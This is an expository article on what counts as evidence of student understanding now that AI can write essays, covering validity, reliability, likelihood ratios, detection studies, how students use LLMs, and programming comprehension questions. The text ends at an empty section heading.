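# Follow-up questions as evidence of student understanding

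## What counts as evidence that a student understands something?

Educational assessment means drawing conclusions about what students know from the few things they write, say or do. Teachers have long taken a good essay as evidence that its writer understood the subject. That evidence is weaker now that large language models (AI systems trained on text) can write good essays on request. Teachers can instead question students about their work or ideas. What counts as evidence of understanding determines whether questioning brings out reasoning that a finished piece of writing cannot.

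Suppose a student hands in a good essay on natural selection. She explains that dark moths came to outnumber pale ones in a wood where soot had blackened the trees because birds ate the moths they could see, the survivors bred, and the offspring inherited the darker colour. Her teacher then asks what would have happened when the trees went dark if every moth in the wood had been pale and genetically identical. A student who understands natural selection can work out that the moths would have stayed pale, however many the birds ate, until a mutation produced a darker one. A student who has only learned the story could have written the same essay, but may answer that the moths would have turned dark because they needed to.

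The essay is a static assessment, meaning that the teacher sets the task in advance and nobody responds while the student works. The teacher's question is a follow-up question because the teacher chose it based on what Maya had just handed in. If the teacher kept asking questions, basing each one on Maya's previous answer, the exchange would be interactive questioning.

Maya's answer could bear on at least three claims: that she wrote the essay, that she understands natural selection, and that answering the question helped her learn. One of these can be true without another. She might have written the essay from a textbook without understanding it, or understood the topic and had an AI system write the essay. Mislevy (1996), in *Evidence and Inference in Educational Assessment*, adopted a rule from the study of legal and intelligence evidence, that data become evidence only once someone has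 shown their relevance to a particular hypothesis. Maya's answer could therefore be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another.

### What "understanding" means

Assessment researchers generally take understanding to mean more than recall. In *Psychometric Principles in Student Assessment*, Mislevy, Wilson and colleagues (2002) describe a middle-school science course whose designers defined understanding as grasping scientific concepts in order to apply them to problems, and warned that this meant more than "factoids". The course had a separate goal of weighing evidence, and in one task for that goal, students played a public health official advising a town on chlorinating its water. One student recommended chlorine, reasoning that it might cause some extra cancers but that cholera would strike far more people and could spread. Markers scored answers from 0 to 4. An answer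 based only on opinion earned 1, and one that gave the major reasons with accurate evidence earned 3. To earn 4, a student had to go further, for instance by questioning where the evidence came from.

Understanding in this sense includes explaining an idea, applying it to a new case, and defending it against an objection. Maya's teacher used the identical moths to test whether she could apply the idea. To test whether she could defend it, the teacher could have objected that soot might have stained the moths directly, and asked how she would rule that out. A good answer would be to breed dark moths somewhere clean and look at the offspring. A student may manage one of these tasks and fail another, so a teacher who says that Maya "understands" should be ready to say which ones she can do.

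Assessors also choose how finely to describe understanding. They can treat it as a level of proficiency, meaning the share of questions on a topic that a student would get right, or as a set of rules in the student's head, some of them faulty. Mislevy gives the example of a child who works out 824 − 157 as 747. The child borrows correctly once, but when a second borrowing is needed, takes the smaller digit from the larger instead. An assessor measuring proficiency would record only an error, while one looking for faulty rules would also learn what to teach next.

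### Validity and reliability

Specialists call the knowledge or ability that an assessment is meant to measure its construct. The National Academies' *Knowing What Students Know* (2001) describes constructs as the aspects of cognition and learning that an assessment targets. Validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. The classic modern account comes from Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American test maker Educational Testing Service. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) argued that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score, not to the test itself. A high mark for Maya's essay may be good evidence that the essay is a clear account of the moths but poor evidence that she understands natural selection.

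Messick named two threats to validity and held that both are present in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation occurs when an assessment measures too little of the construct, the knowledge or ability it is meant to measure. For example, an essay that only requires retelling a familiar case doesn't test whether a student can apply ideas to new cases, so a student can score well without the part of understanding the teacher cares about most. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores differ because of something other than the construct. It can lower marks, as when weak readers fail a history test because it is too wordy. It can also raise them, as when a student has already read the passage in a reading test or, in an extreme case, submits an essay that somebody else wrote.

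Questioning Maya aloud lets the teacher measure more, but it also introduces new irrelevant differences, such as nerves or the teacher's trouble with her accent. It is harder to say whether quick thinking under pressure is irrelevant too or is part of understanding natural selection. Messick gives a similar example. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a goal. The examiner has to define the construct and defend that choice, because inspecting the scores can't settle the question.

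Messick also thought questioning could help check the tests themselves. He thought that directly probing the processes behind people's answers was possibly the most illuminating evidence about what a score means. At its simplest, this could involve asking test-takers, during trials, how they had solved a problem. Marking an individual student is a different task, but both rest on the idea that a correct answer doesn't by itself show how the student reached it.

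Messick also counted the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity, though some measurement specialists objected that this overloaded the concept. On his view, if expecting questions led students to study more carefully, that would bear on the validity of questioning as a practice, even though it would not be evidence that Maya understands anything.

Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines reliability as the consistency of scores across occasions of testing, editions of a test and raters. Measuring it is usually compared to weighing a stone ten times and looking at how much the readings vary. Mislevy and colleagues point out that students differ from stones because someone who learns from a task brings different knowledge to the second attempt.

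In the simplest model of a test, an observed score is the student's true score plus random error. The reliability coefficient is then the share of the variation between students that comes from true differences:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

In a made-up example from Mislevy and colleagues, true scores have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10 points, so a variance of 100. Errors have a variance of 25, which gives a reliability of 0.8. A student called Sue scores 70, 75 and 85 on three equivalent tests. The best estimate of her true score is 74.6, with an uncertainty of about 2.8 points either way, compared with about 4.5 after only one test.

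This matters for questioning because a conversation takes time and so can cover only a few topics. Messick described a conflict between depth of examination and breadth of coverage. If the teacher had asked Maya about antibiotic resistance instead of identical moths, she might have done better or worse, and a different teacher might have judged the same answer differently. The American Educational Research Association (AERA) treats both kinds of difference as measurement error in *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014).

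### From claim to question

Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond developed evidence-centred design, a way of planning assessments. It starts from three questions that Messick posed: what knowledge or skill the assessor wants to make a claim about, what behaviour would reveal it, and what task would bring out that behaviour. In *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, Mislevy and Riconscente (2005) describe assessment design as building an argument before turning it into tasks, marking criteria and scores.

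For Maya, the claim might be that she understands why selection needs inherited variation. She would support it by reasoning correctly about a population without variation and giving the reason. The question about identical moths lets her show this. Asking her to describe the peppered moth would not, because she could answer completely and accurately without mentioning what happens when variation is missing. Working from claim to behaviour to question also exposes the common mistake of setting a familiar task and deciding afterwards what a good mark on it means.

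To complete the plan, the assessor also needs rules for turning a performance into a judgement and some account of how strongly that judgement should change beliefs about the student. The rules are usually a rubric, which is a written list of criteria and levels.

An argument of this kind always has rival explanations. Mislevy and Riconscente give the example of a witness who saw the defendant driving a red car soon after one was stolen. The defendant may be guilty, or a friend may have lent her a different red car. Mislevy and colleagues analyze an essay in the same way. Sue's essay on Hamlet's indecisiveness illustrates it with three incidents from the play. The teacher concludes that Sue can use specifics to illustrate a character, relying on the general rule that students who know a writing technique will use it when an assignment calls for it. The rival explanation is that Sue did not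 write the essay, which becomes more plausible if it closely resembles the character description in a published study guide.

The general rule in that example is based on the imagined teacher's experience over the past three terms, when students' grasp of the techniques in in-depth interviews matched their performance in their essays. The essays count as evidence of understanding because their results agreed with the interviews. If students start writing under different conditions, the earlier agreement no longer shows that essays are reliable evidence, and someone has to compare essays with interviews again.

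Schools use fixed tasks mainly because one argument, once worked out, serves thousands of students. Mislevy and colleagues add that the assessor must watch for individuals whom the common argument does not fit. Their example is Richard, who scores 70, 75 and 10 on three equivalent tests, a pattern with odds of less than one in a billion under the model. The scores are enough to signal a problem but not to explain it. An explanation requires more data, gathered case by case and at greater expense, and a follow-up question is one way to get that data.

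They also observe that the structure of the argument needs to be standardised, but the form of the data may vary. In the American Advanced Placement examination in studio art, students choose their own media and themes, and raters judge every portfolio by shared criteria. By the same reasoning, a teacher may ask students different questions, provided that each question bears on the same claim and the teacher marks all the answers by the same rules. It is still difficult to show that the questions were comparably hard.

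### How far one answer should move belief

The tutorial *Likelihood and Its Applications* (2018) defines the strength of a piece of evidence as the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if one hypothesis is true divided by their probability if the other is true. A ratio of 1 means that the data favour neither hypothesis.

Suppose that half the students in a class of 100 understand natural selection. Of those who understand it, 80% write a good essay, and of those who do not, 20% do. The class then produces 40 good essays by students who understand and 10 by students who do not, so a good essay raises the probability that its writer understands from 50% to 80%. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives odds of 4 to 1.

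If AI help changes the figures to 90% and 80%, then 45 good essays come from students who understand and 40 from students who do not, so the teacher's belief rises only to about 53%. The ratio falls to 1.125, which makes a good essay almost no evidence of understanding.

The teacher next asks those 85 students a follow-up question that 80% of students who understand answer well, compared with 20% of the others. Of the 45 who understand, 36 answer well, as do 8 of the 40 who don't. A good answer therefore raises the probability that a student understands to about 82%, and a poor answer lowers it to about 22%. A good essay followed by a good answer now raises the probability about as high as a good essay alone once did. With the original essay figures, the two together would have raised it to 94%.

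The multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given understanding. Among students who understand, those with good essays must be no more likely than the rest to answer well, and the same must hold among students who don't understand. Mislevy explains the idea with sneezing and watery eyes. They occur together because one underlying reaction causes both, and once a doctor knows about the reaction, the sneezing gives no further information about the eyes. Essays and answers can fail this condition if, for example, the AI system that wrote the essay also coached its user on likely questions. Then 60% of the students without understanding, instead of 20%, might answer well. The teacher would hear 24 good answers from them and 36 from students who understand, so the probability of understanding after a good answer would be 60%. A question whose wording gives away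 part of the answer causes a similar problem.

Mislevy analysed a set of balance-beam problems that the psychologist Robert Siegler had given to children, who had to predict which way a beam with weights on it would tip. Children at an early stage attend only to weight. Later they realise that distance from the centre matters too, but do not know how to combine the two. On problems where the heavier side goes down even though the weight on the other side is farther from the centre, the early-stage child is right about 97% of the time, for the wrong reason. The more advanced child is right only about a third of the time, a rate that the model assumed. A correct answer on these problems is therefore evidence for the cruder way of thinking, with a likelihood ratio of roughly 3 to 1.

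A different problem, with equal weights at unequal distances, separates the same children sharply. A child at the weight-only stage answers it correctly about 3% of the time, and a child at the more advanced stage about 98%. Mislevy started from the estimated proportions of children at each of five stages and calculated how one correct answer should change the probability that a child is at each stage. The probability of the weight-only stage falls from 23% to 1%, and the probability of the more advanced stage rises from 28% to 47%.

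### Other statistics

Studies of interviews, tutors and oral examinations often also report correlations and effect sizes. A correlation runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, so two examiners' marks can correlate perfectly even if one marks every student ten points lower. An effect size in standard deviations is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores, so 0.5 means a difference of five points on a test whose standard deviation is 10.

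Kappa measures how much two examiners agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. If two examiners each pass 90% of candidates, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 88% gives a kappa of only about 0.33.

Two different coefficients are called alpha. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, measures agreement beyond chance, and it can handle more than two markers. Cronbach's alpha uses the relations between the parts of a test to estimate how consistently they measure something, which may not be the intended construct.

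## What does an essay show now that AI can write one?

### What an essay records

Maya had days to plan her essay, read for it and rewrite it, so it reflects what she can do with time to think. She also had to sustain an argument over several paragraphs, deciding which facts to use, which sources to trust and how to order the material. Charles Sturt University's *Extended written response questions* says the format tests whether students can organise their thoughts and leaves little room for guessing, but favours skilled writers and covers only a small part of a course.

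An essay is a permanent record too. A second marker can read exactly what the first read, and a student who appeals her mark can point to a particular sentence. The university can also hide her name, so the marker does not know who she is or how she speaks. Markers still disagree about essays, but anonymity removes some sources of bias that a face-to-face conversation brings back.

The essay shows what Maya decided but not why. She may have chosen the moths over antibiotic resistance because they make the role of inheritance clearer, or because the textbook chapter was about moths. If she considered and rejected the idea that soot had stained the moths, the essay may not show it. She answers the objections she thought of, but her teacher can't tell how she would answer a new one.

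None of this is new, but it mattered less when teachers could assume that a student who handed in a good argument had probably worked through the reasoning behind it.

### Do essays measure higher-order thinking better?

Hift (2014), in *Should essays and other 'open-ended'-type questions retain a place*, reviewed the evidence and rejected the belief that essays test higher-order thinking, at least for final written examinations in clinical medicine. Many teachers defend essays because they hold this belief. Higher-order thinking means analysing, applying and evaluating rather than recalling.

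One of his examples is a multiple-choice question about a young woman with nosebleeds, weight loss, swollen glands and very few platelets. The candidate must pick the most urgent of five treatments. All five are used in patients who look much like her, so the list offers few clues. To choose well, the candidate has to work out that the woman probably has HIV and that her immune system is probably destroying her platelets, and then decide which problem to treat first.

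Hift argues on statistical grounds that written and multiple-choice tests rank students in nearly the same order. A meta-analysis by Rodriguez found an average correlation of 0.92 between the two formats across 21 studies that used the same questions in both, and 0.85 across 35 studies that used different questions. Multiple choice also needs far less testing time. In a study of university-entrance examinations, a 75-minute multiple-choice paper was as reliable as a three-hour written one. Hift accepts that written questions might measure something slightly different, but argues that the extra error in marking them outweighs whatever they add.

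Hift also found that written questions often fail to test what their defenders value. In one carefully prepared set of medical examinations, more than half of the multiple-choice questions tested higher-order thinking, compared with a quarter of the questions that asked for short written answers about a case. Hift attributes this to examiners who want consistent marks and so break a question into small parts with fixed answers. These parts tend to test knowledge of facts. He holds that the way examiners word a question matters more than its format.

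The argument is weaker outside medicine and science. One study that Hift cites found a correlation of 0.94 between the formats in algebra and biology, but 0.83 in American government and 0.74 in English. At 0.74, the scores share only a little over half of their variation. Essays may therefore measure something distinct in the subjects that rely on them most. Hift also concedes that open questions probably reveal intermediate steps in a student's thinking, which helps a teacher diagnose a difficulty even if the questions barely change the final ranking.

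In *Do different response formats affect how test takers approach a clinical reasoning task?*, Schauber, Hautz and colleagues (2021) tested whether students with similar scores can be thinking differently. They randomly assigned 54 medical students to diagnose six patients with breathlessness, either by choosing from a list of 20 diagnoses or by typing their own. The students who typed got fewer diagnoses right. For example, they recognised chronic obstructive pulmonary disease 77% of the time, against 93% for those with the list.

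All the students then took a three-question test of whether they could resist a tempting wrong answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Scores on this test correlated at 0.70 with correct diagnoses among students choosing from the list, and at −0.07 among those who typed. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few students and cases, and typing a diagnosis is very different from writing an essay. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high correlation between two formats as proof that they require the same thinking. Schauber and colleagues concluded that neither format was more valid in general and that examiners should mix them.

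Others defend written answers for their effect on learning. Bird, Olvet and colleagues (2019), in *Patients don't come with multiple choice options*, surveyed 274 students at a medical school that used short written answers, and 54% preferred them to multiple choice. This survey is evidence of what students prefer, and only indirectly of what the answers measure.

Both sides of this debate assumed that the student had produced the answer. Without supervision, nobody can assume that for either format.

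### AI text in place of student work

The best-known test of whether AI text passes as student work took place in the summer of 2023. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, created 33 fictitious students at the University of Reading in England. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to answer take-home exams in five undergraduate psychology modules. Some exams asked for four answers of up to 200 words within two and a half hours, and others for a 1,500-word essay within eight hours. The researchers used a standard prompt and did not edit the wording of the answers. Their 63 submissions were marked alongside 1,134 real ones. Marking was anonymous, and the markers did not know about the trial.

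Markers flagged four of the 63 AI-written submissions for suspected misconduct of any kind, so 94% went undetected. They mentioned AI in only two of those four cases. All four were sets of short answers, and none of the 17 essays was flagged.

The AI submissions scored about 5 percentage points higher than the students', or half a classification boundary, and only 16% of student submissions beat the median AI grade for their module. The exception was a final-year module in which the AI essays scored towards the bottom of the range. Scarfe and colleagues thought this might reflect GPT-4's trouble with abstract reasoning, but they had submitted only three essays to that module.

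The trial measured how easily someone who understands nothing can hand in good work. At Reading in 2023, doing so took one prompt. The trial could not show how many real students did the same.

More recent trials were published well after the models they tested went out of date. In *Susceptibility of Assessment Types to AI-Generated Content*, Wani, Liem and colleagues (2026) had academics at La Trobe University in Australia mark 18 AI assignments and 15 student ones without knowing which were which. The AI work came from GPT-4 and o1-preview, a 2024 model. It averaged 88% on the factual questions of an online quiz, 69% on a reflective essay about a work placement, 42% on database programming and 7% on assigning medical codes to patient cases. The two low scores are a poor guide to the models students could use by the time the study was published. Giving the model the marking rubric raised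 its results on some written tasks, to as much as 80%. Universities publish rubrics to show students what markers want, and they also work as instructions for an AI system.

As of late 2026, the broadest evidence is a survey of opinion. England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, and the charity Advance HE gathered the views of 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) reports the research's conclusion that students could use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement of their own, sometimes in minutes.

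### Can markers or software spot it?

Markers do little better in other settings. Chowdhury and Khan (2026), in *Evaluation in the Age of AI*, describe a study by Deans and colleagues in which experts reading graduate coursework from their own field identified AI text only marginally more often than chance. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* cites a similar result for personal statements, where readers could not tell AI essays from human ones and gave the AI essays slightly higher scores.

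Tutors do notice some AI use. In *Generative AI tools in reflective essays*, a teaching assistant describes an essay in which one part read like a postgraduate's work and another like a first-year student's. The change in style gave it away. An essay written entirely by AI has no such change, which may be why the Reading essays went unnoticed.

AI detection software has a different weakness because it produces a number but no source. Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism detectors, points out that those tools produced a matching sentence and a publication date, which a student could check and a hearing panel could weigh. OpenAI withdrew its detector, which caught only 26% of AI text. Turnitin, which many universities use to check submissions, first claimed that its detector caught 97% of AI text with fewer than 1 false alarm in 100, but later acknowledged that results in real use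 differed from those in its laboratory.

False alarms also fall unevenly. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The test dates from 2023 and detectors have changed since, so this is not a current error rate, but it shows how bad the problem can be for one group. Even if a detector with that false-alarm rate caught every AI essay, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of only 100 ÷ 61, or about 1.6, for these writers. A teacher who thought AI use was 50% likely before the flag would put it at about 62% afterward, which is a poor basis for an accusation.

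Many staff seem to lack confidence in AI detectors. Chowdhury and Khan surveyed 20 people at universities in North America and Bangladesh, a very small sample. Fifteen worked or studied at institutions that relied heavily on detectors, but only 4 had high confidence in them.

Even a perfect detector would only settle who wrote the words, which is a separate matter from whether the student understands the subject.

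### How students use AI in the work they submit

Corsi (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, cites a 2025 survey of British undergraduates in which 92% used generative AI and 88% had used it in preparing assessed work. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) gives the 2026 figures as 95% and 94%. When nearly everyone uses AI, we learn almost nothing about a student from the fact that she used it, but we might learn something from how she used it.

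In *Relying on LLMs*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 computer science students' chat records with the students, then showed six instructors the practices they found. The instructors objected most clearly to students having AI generate their writing or solve their quizzes, but broadly accepted its use for ideas, revision, correcting quiz answers and finding information. A survey that asks only whether students used AI for assessed work counts all these uses together.

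*What the submission does not show* (Kontorovich and Wallach, 2026) is the closest study of how students' use of LLMs relates to the work they hand in. The researchers followed 23 first-year students in a linear algebra course at an Israeli teacher-training college, where the teacher encouraged the use of LLMs. For three homework tasks, students submitted screenshots of their whole conversation with the LLM along with their solution. The resulting 59 pairs of conversation and solution contained 429 mathematical prompts.

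Students asked the LLM to explain a term or a step in about 43% of their prompts, asked whether their own idea was right in 28%, and asked it to solve the problem in 26%. In a few prompts, they asked it to continue a solution they had begun, or told it that its mathematics was wrong. Of the 15 students who completed all three tasks, 10 changed their main way of prompting between tasks, so one student's conversation about one assignment is weak evidence of how that student usually works.

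The submissions varied far less. In 53 of the 59 cases, the student submitted the LLM's solution unchanged or with minor revisions. One student, Hanna, had asked the LLM what a term meant, asked about an unclear word in its reply, and proposed her own conjecture for it to check. She then submitted a solution almost identical to the LLM's, and it showed none of this work.

When students had mainly asked the LLM to solve the problem, 16 of 17 submissions stayed close to its answer, as did 27 of 30 when students had mainly asked for explanations or checked their own ideas. This gives a rough likelihood ratio of 1.05, so closeness to the LLM's text is almost no evidence that the student handed over the thinking. Submitting the answer unchanged is stronger evidence. It happened in 9 of the 17 solution-seeking cases and in 5 of the other 42, a ratio of about 4.4, but a student can remove that sign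 by changing a few words.

A student called Shai changed an LLM's answer before submitting it. The task was to decide whether two matrices (grids of numbers), neither of them all zeros, could multiply to give a grid of zeros. The LLM gave a pair in which one row was 9, 8, 7, and Shai submitted the same pair with that row changed to 4, 5, 6. The answer is still correct because the product is zero whatever numbers are in that row. Shai may have understood why, or may have wanted the answer to look less like a copy, and the submission fits both explanations equally well.

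The study covered only short mathematical solutions by future teachers, who may care more about explanations than most students do. Some of the minor revisions only repaired formulas that the right-to-left Hebrew layout had scrambled. The researchers also did not measure what students understood, so a student who asked for several explanations may not have followed any of them.

### Could process records or supervised writing be enough?

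If the finished text has lost its value as evidence, universities could collect evidence of how students produced it, or watch them write. Either would avoid having to question everyone. Times Higher Education's *Assessing students' academic writing when AI can produce a first draft* (2026) recommends asking students to show more of their writing and judgement. Chowdhury and Khan favour annotated drafts and revision logs, and some instructors interviewed by Lin and colleagues already mark prompts and usage logs. *Prompting the Professoriate* (Lopez-Miranda, Timbers and Alexander, 2025) draws on interviews with 42 data science instructors, and its list of changes to assessment includes both "process proof" and a return to work in class.

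The Israeli study partly supports this. The conversations revealed differences between students whose submissions looked alike, as a process record should. Hanna's teacher could learn from her screenshots that she had formed a conjecture. Chowdhury and Khan go further and state that pilot programmes have given significantly more accurate pictures of student understanding, but they cite no study.

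The records also have gaps. Kontorovich and Wallach note that a prompt does not reveal the student's goal. A student might ask for an explanation of a term because they are confused, because the task instructions require it or because they want text to submit. The screenshots would not show whether a student had also asked a classmate or opened a textbook. The students knew that their teacher would read the conversations, so they may have tried to make a better impression. But 70% of the conversations still included a request to solve the problem, which suggests that they did not change their behaviour much.

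A student can copy an AI essay into a document by hand over three evenings, with pauses and corrections, and produce a convincing version history. Marking these records would give students a stronger reason to fake them. Honest students face pressure to hide their AI use even where the rules allow it. Chowdhury and Khan cite research in which such students feared that declaring it would lower their marks.

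Process records are therefore better evidence of authorship than of understanding, and they will probably become weaker evidence of both once grades depend on them. A full history of Maya's essay might persuade her teacher that she wrote every word, but it would not show whether she could work out what happens to identical pale moths. Kontorovich and Wallach propose that researchers study what goes on between prompts by combining the conversations with interviews or asking students to think aloud, which means questioning students again.

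Supervised writing gives much stronger evidence of authorship, and Scarfe and colleagues called it a simple way to deal with AI misconduct in examinations. Princeton, which had long trusted students under an honour code, decided in 2026 to require supervision at all in-person examinations. Students can still cheat under supervision. Times Higher Education's *'Checkmate' looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) covers a New Zealand case involving glasses with built-in AI, which an expert called the tip of the iceberg. But cheating in a supervised hall takes equipment and nerve, so it is harder than prompting an AI at home.

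The larger problem is that supervision removes much of what made the essay worth setting. A student with two hours and no library can't show how she finds and weighs sources, or what she can do with a week to think. A supervised essay also takes up examination time that could go to multiple-choice questions, which Hift's evidence suggests yield far more information per minute. The case for a supervised essay is strongest in subjects such as English, where the two formats seem to measure partly different things.

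A supervised exam can still include an unfamiliar problem, such as the question about identical moths. Maya's teacher could get some of the evidence a follow-up question would have given, from every student at once and under the same conditions. But if Maya wrote only that the moths would stay pale "because there is no variation", the marker would have to decide whether she understood that phrase or had memorised it.

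## Can students explain the work they hand in?

Maya's teacher could find out by asking her what the phrase means. Researchers have tried this most directly in programming courses, where students hand in a program and then answer questions about it. Programming suits the experiment because a computer can check whether a program works and calculate the right answers to many questions about it. This lets researchers count the students who hand in correct work but cannot explain it.

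In *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically*, Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva (2021) introduced the name "questions about learners' code" for questions that a computer asks a student about specific parts of a program the student wrote. They had seen students copy code they barely understood from internet forums, or change an example until it happened to work. Teachers can catch this by talking to students, but not in very large courses. The computer's questions are follow-up questions, but in most versions the software moves on after the student answers once.

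### How software builds a question from a program

Caniço and Santos (2026), in *Summative Assessment of Program Comprehension in CS1 with Questions About Learners’ Code*, reproduce a short program that a student in Lisbon wrote for an introductory course in the programming language Java:

```
1  static int countDivisors(int a) {
2      int n = 1;
3      int d = 0;
4      while (n <= a) {
5          if (a % n == 0)
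6              d = d + 1;
7          n = n + 1;
8      }
9      return d;
10 }
```

The program counts the divisors of a number `a`, which are the whole numbers that divide it exactly. The variable `n` starts at 1 and goes up by one on each pass through the loop on lines 4 to 8. The expression `a % n` is the remainder from dividing `a` by `n`, and whenever it equals zero, `d` goes up by one. Given 7, the program returns 2, because only 1 and 7 divide 7 exactly.

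To write questions about a student's program, software first lists each function, variable and loop and the line where it occurs. It then runs the program on a chosen input and records every value that each variable takes. *Automated Questionnaires About Students' JavaScript Programs* (Lehtinen, Haaranen and Leinonen, 2023) describes a tool that does this for JavaScript. The tool fills gaps in question templates with names, line numbers and values from the student's program, and gets the correct answers from the same data. It uses a template about loops only if the program contains a loop, and teachers can switch off templates that do not suit the assignment. Caniço and Santos take the inputs from the assignment's test cases, because a random input might break a rule of the task, such as a requirement that a list already be in order.

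Templates of this kind give three questions about the Lisbon program:

1. *What is the name of the function's parameter?* A parameter is the name a program gives to an input, so the answer is `a`. The question tests whether the student knows the term and can find the thing it refers to. She can answer without knowing what the program does.
2. *Which values does `n` take when the program runs on 7?* The answer is 1 to 8, because the loop stops only when `n` has passed 7. This tests whether the student can trace the program, meaning follow it step by step as the computer would. The software makes wrong options by altering the recorded values. The option 1 to 7 drops the last value, 2 to 8 drops the first, and 0, 1, 2 are the values of `d`.
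3. *What is the purpose of the condition on line 5?* It checks that `n` divides `a` exactly, so that `d` counts only divisors. The student has to know why the line is there. Software can ask this easily, but a person or an LLM has to mark the answer.

Unlike the question about identical moths, none of these requires the student to apply an idea to a new case. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot, suggests asking students to predict what a program would do if someone changed or removed part of it. For example, if line 4 of the Lisbon program had `<` in place of `<=`, the loop would stop before testing 7 itself and the program would return 1.

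### What happened when students answered

In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (2021), Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen questioned working adults in Finland who were taking an online introduction to web programming in autumn 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. After each of three exercises, students filled in a short form about the program they had just submitted. The researchers wrote the questions by hand, so everyone got the same ones, but each student had to answer them about their own program. Students earned the points for any answer.

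In one exercise, students wrote a function that took a musical note and a pitch number, such as G and 4, and returned them together as G4. The form asked for the names of the two parameters, where their values came from during testing, and how returning a value differs from printing it. In another, students used one loop inside another to print countdowns for three rocket launches, then described what each loop did. The last was an on-screen piano that recorded the notes a user played, and the form asked which parts ran when the page opened and which ran when the user clicked a key.

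One researcher sorted the answers into categories, one of which was "incorrect or irrelevant". A second researcher sorted 18% of them again and agreed 86% of the time. In the note exercise, 95% of students could name the parameters, but 33% could not explain where the values came from and 28% could not explain the difference between returning and printing. Of the 72 students whose programs passed every automatic test, 27 got at least one question wrong. In the rocket exercise, 20 of 66 did. Some wrongly claimed that the inner loop printed "Lift off!". About half failed at least one piano question, but only 33 students answered that form.

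The researchers then compared students whose programs had all passed. After the note exercise, those who had explained their programs correctly earned a median of 98% of the exercise points in the next four chapters, against 50% for those who had not. They also attempted more of the exercises near the end of the course (75% against 33%). After the rocket exercise, the gap in points was smaller (86% against 71%) and could easily be due to chance. Lehtinen and colleagues suspected that the rocket questions were too open-ended to separate students well. Students with more programming experience also answered better (the correlation with having taken an earlier course was 0.43), so experience may explain part of the link between good answers and later points.

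A wrong answer did not always mean the student was confused. Many students were not native English speakers, and the course was in English. One wrote that "event listeners are activated" when the page opens. An event listener is code that waits for something to happen, such as a click. The student may have meant either that the page starts listening, which is right, or that the code runs immediately, which is wrong. The form did not allow a follow-up question to find out which. Lehtinen and colleagues concluded that they could not yet tell whether the questions measured understanding, knowledge of terminology or only careful answering.

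### Replications and a test for marks

In *Automated Questions About Learners’ Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023) repeated the experiment with 291 engineering students who had already passed a programming course. Each student wrote a program that averaged daily rainfall figures while ignoring negative numbers and letters. Software then generated two or three multiple-choice questions about each program. The researchers kept the questions simple, but 79 students (27%) got at least one wrong.

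Some questions predicted course performance better than others. Students who failed to pick out the variable names in their own program did no worse in the course than the rest. Students who did not know which line could trigger the program's error handling earned a median of 4,228 course points, compared with 5,366 for those who did. The gap was larger for a question about the purpose of a line, but only 10 students got that one wrong. Knowing the vocabulary seems to matter less to course performance than knowing what the program does.

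Caniço and Santos, in *Integrating Questions About Learners’ Code in an Automated Assessment System*, built the questions into a month-long Java course in 2025. The 13 students, all from outside science and engineering, gave 889 answers and got 75% right. In the 2026 study that contains the divisor program, 18 students at the same university took a supervised 30-minute test of 15 questions, all but a few about code they had submitted earlier in the semester. Students found the same types of question hard in both studies.

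| What the question asked | Correct in the 2025 course | Correct in the 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| What value the program returns | 94% | 94% |
| Names of the parameters | 85% | 89% |
| Values a variable takes | 67% | 64% |
| How many times a loop repeats | 59% | 74% |
| How many times a variable receives a value | 64% | 39% |

Students almost always knew what their program returned, but that question is the easiest to answer without reading the code. Anyone who knows that the Lisbon program counts divisors can work out that it returns 2 for the number 7. Students had more trouble with the steps the program took to reach its result. Some of their errors were slips in counting. For example, some students in the 2025 course did not count a variable's starting value as one of the values it had received. This happened in about one in five of the answers where the mistake was possible.

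The same question can also become harder when the program changes. In the 2025 course, 75% of answers about loop repetitions were right in one module and 30% in the next, where the loops had more variables to track. Students who write simpler programs may therefore get easier questions, which makes scores hard to compare. In the 2026 test, Caniço and Santos found no sign that the length of students' programs affected their scores, but 18 students are too few to rule out an effect.

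Scores on the 2026 test correlated at 0.78 with the students' marks on a handwritten programming exam, so the questions measure something close to programming ability. However, the volunteers were stronger than the class as a whole, averaging 70% on the exam against 57%. Students lost a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer, which Caniço and Santos thought would deter guessing, but with four options a blind guess still gains 0.06 of a mark on average. A penalty of a third of a mark would cancel that gain.

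Supervision matters here as much as for essays, because an LLM that can write a student's program can usually also answer multiple-choice questions about it.

### Questions written by an LLM

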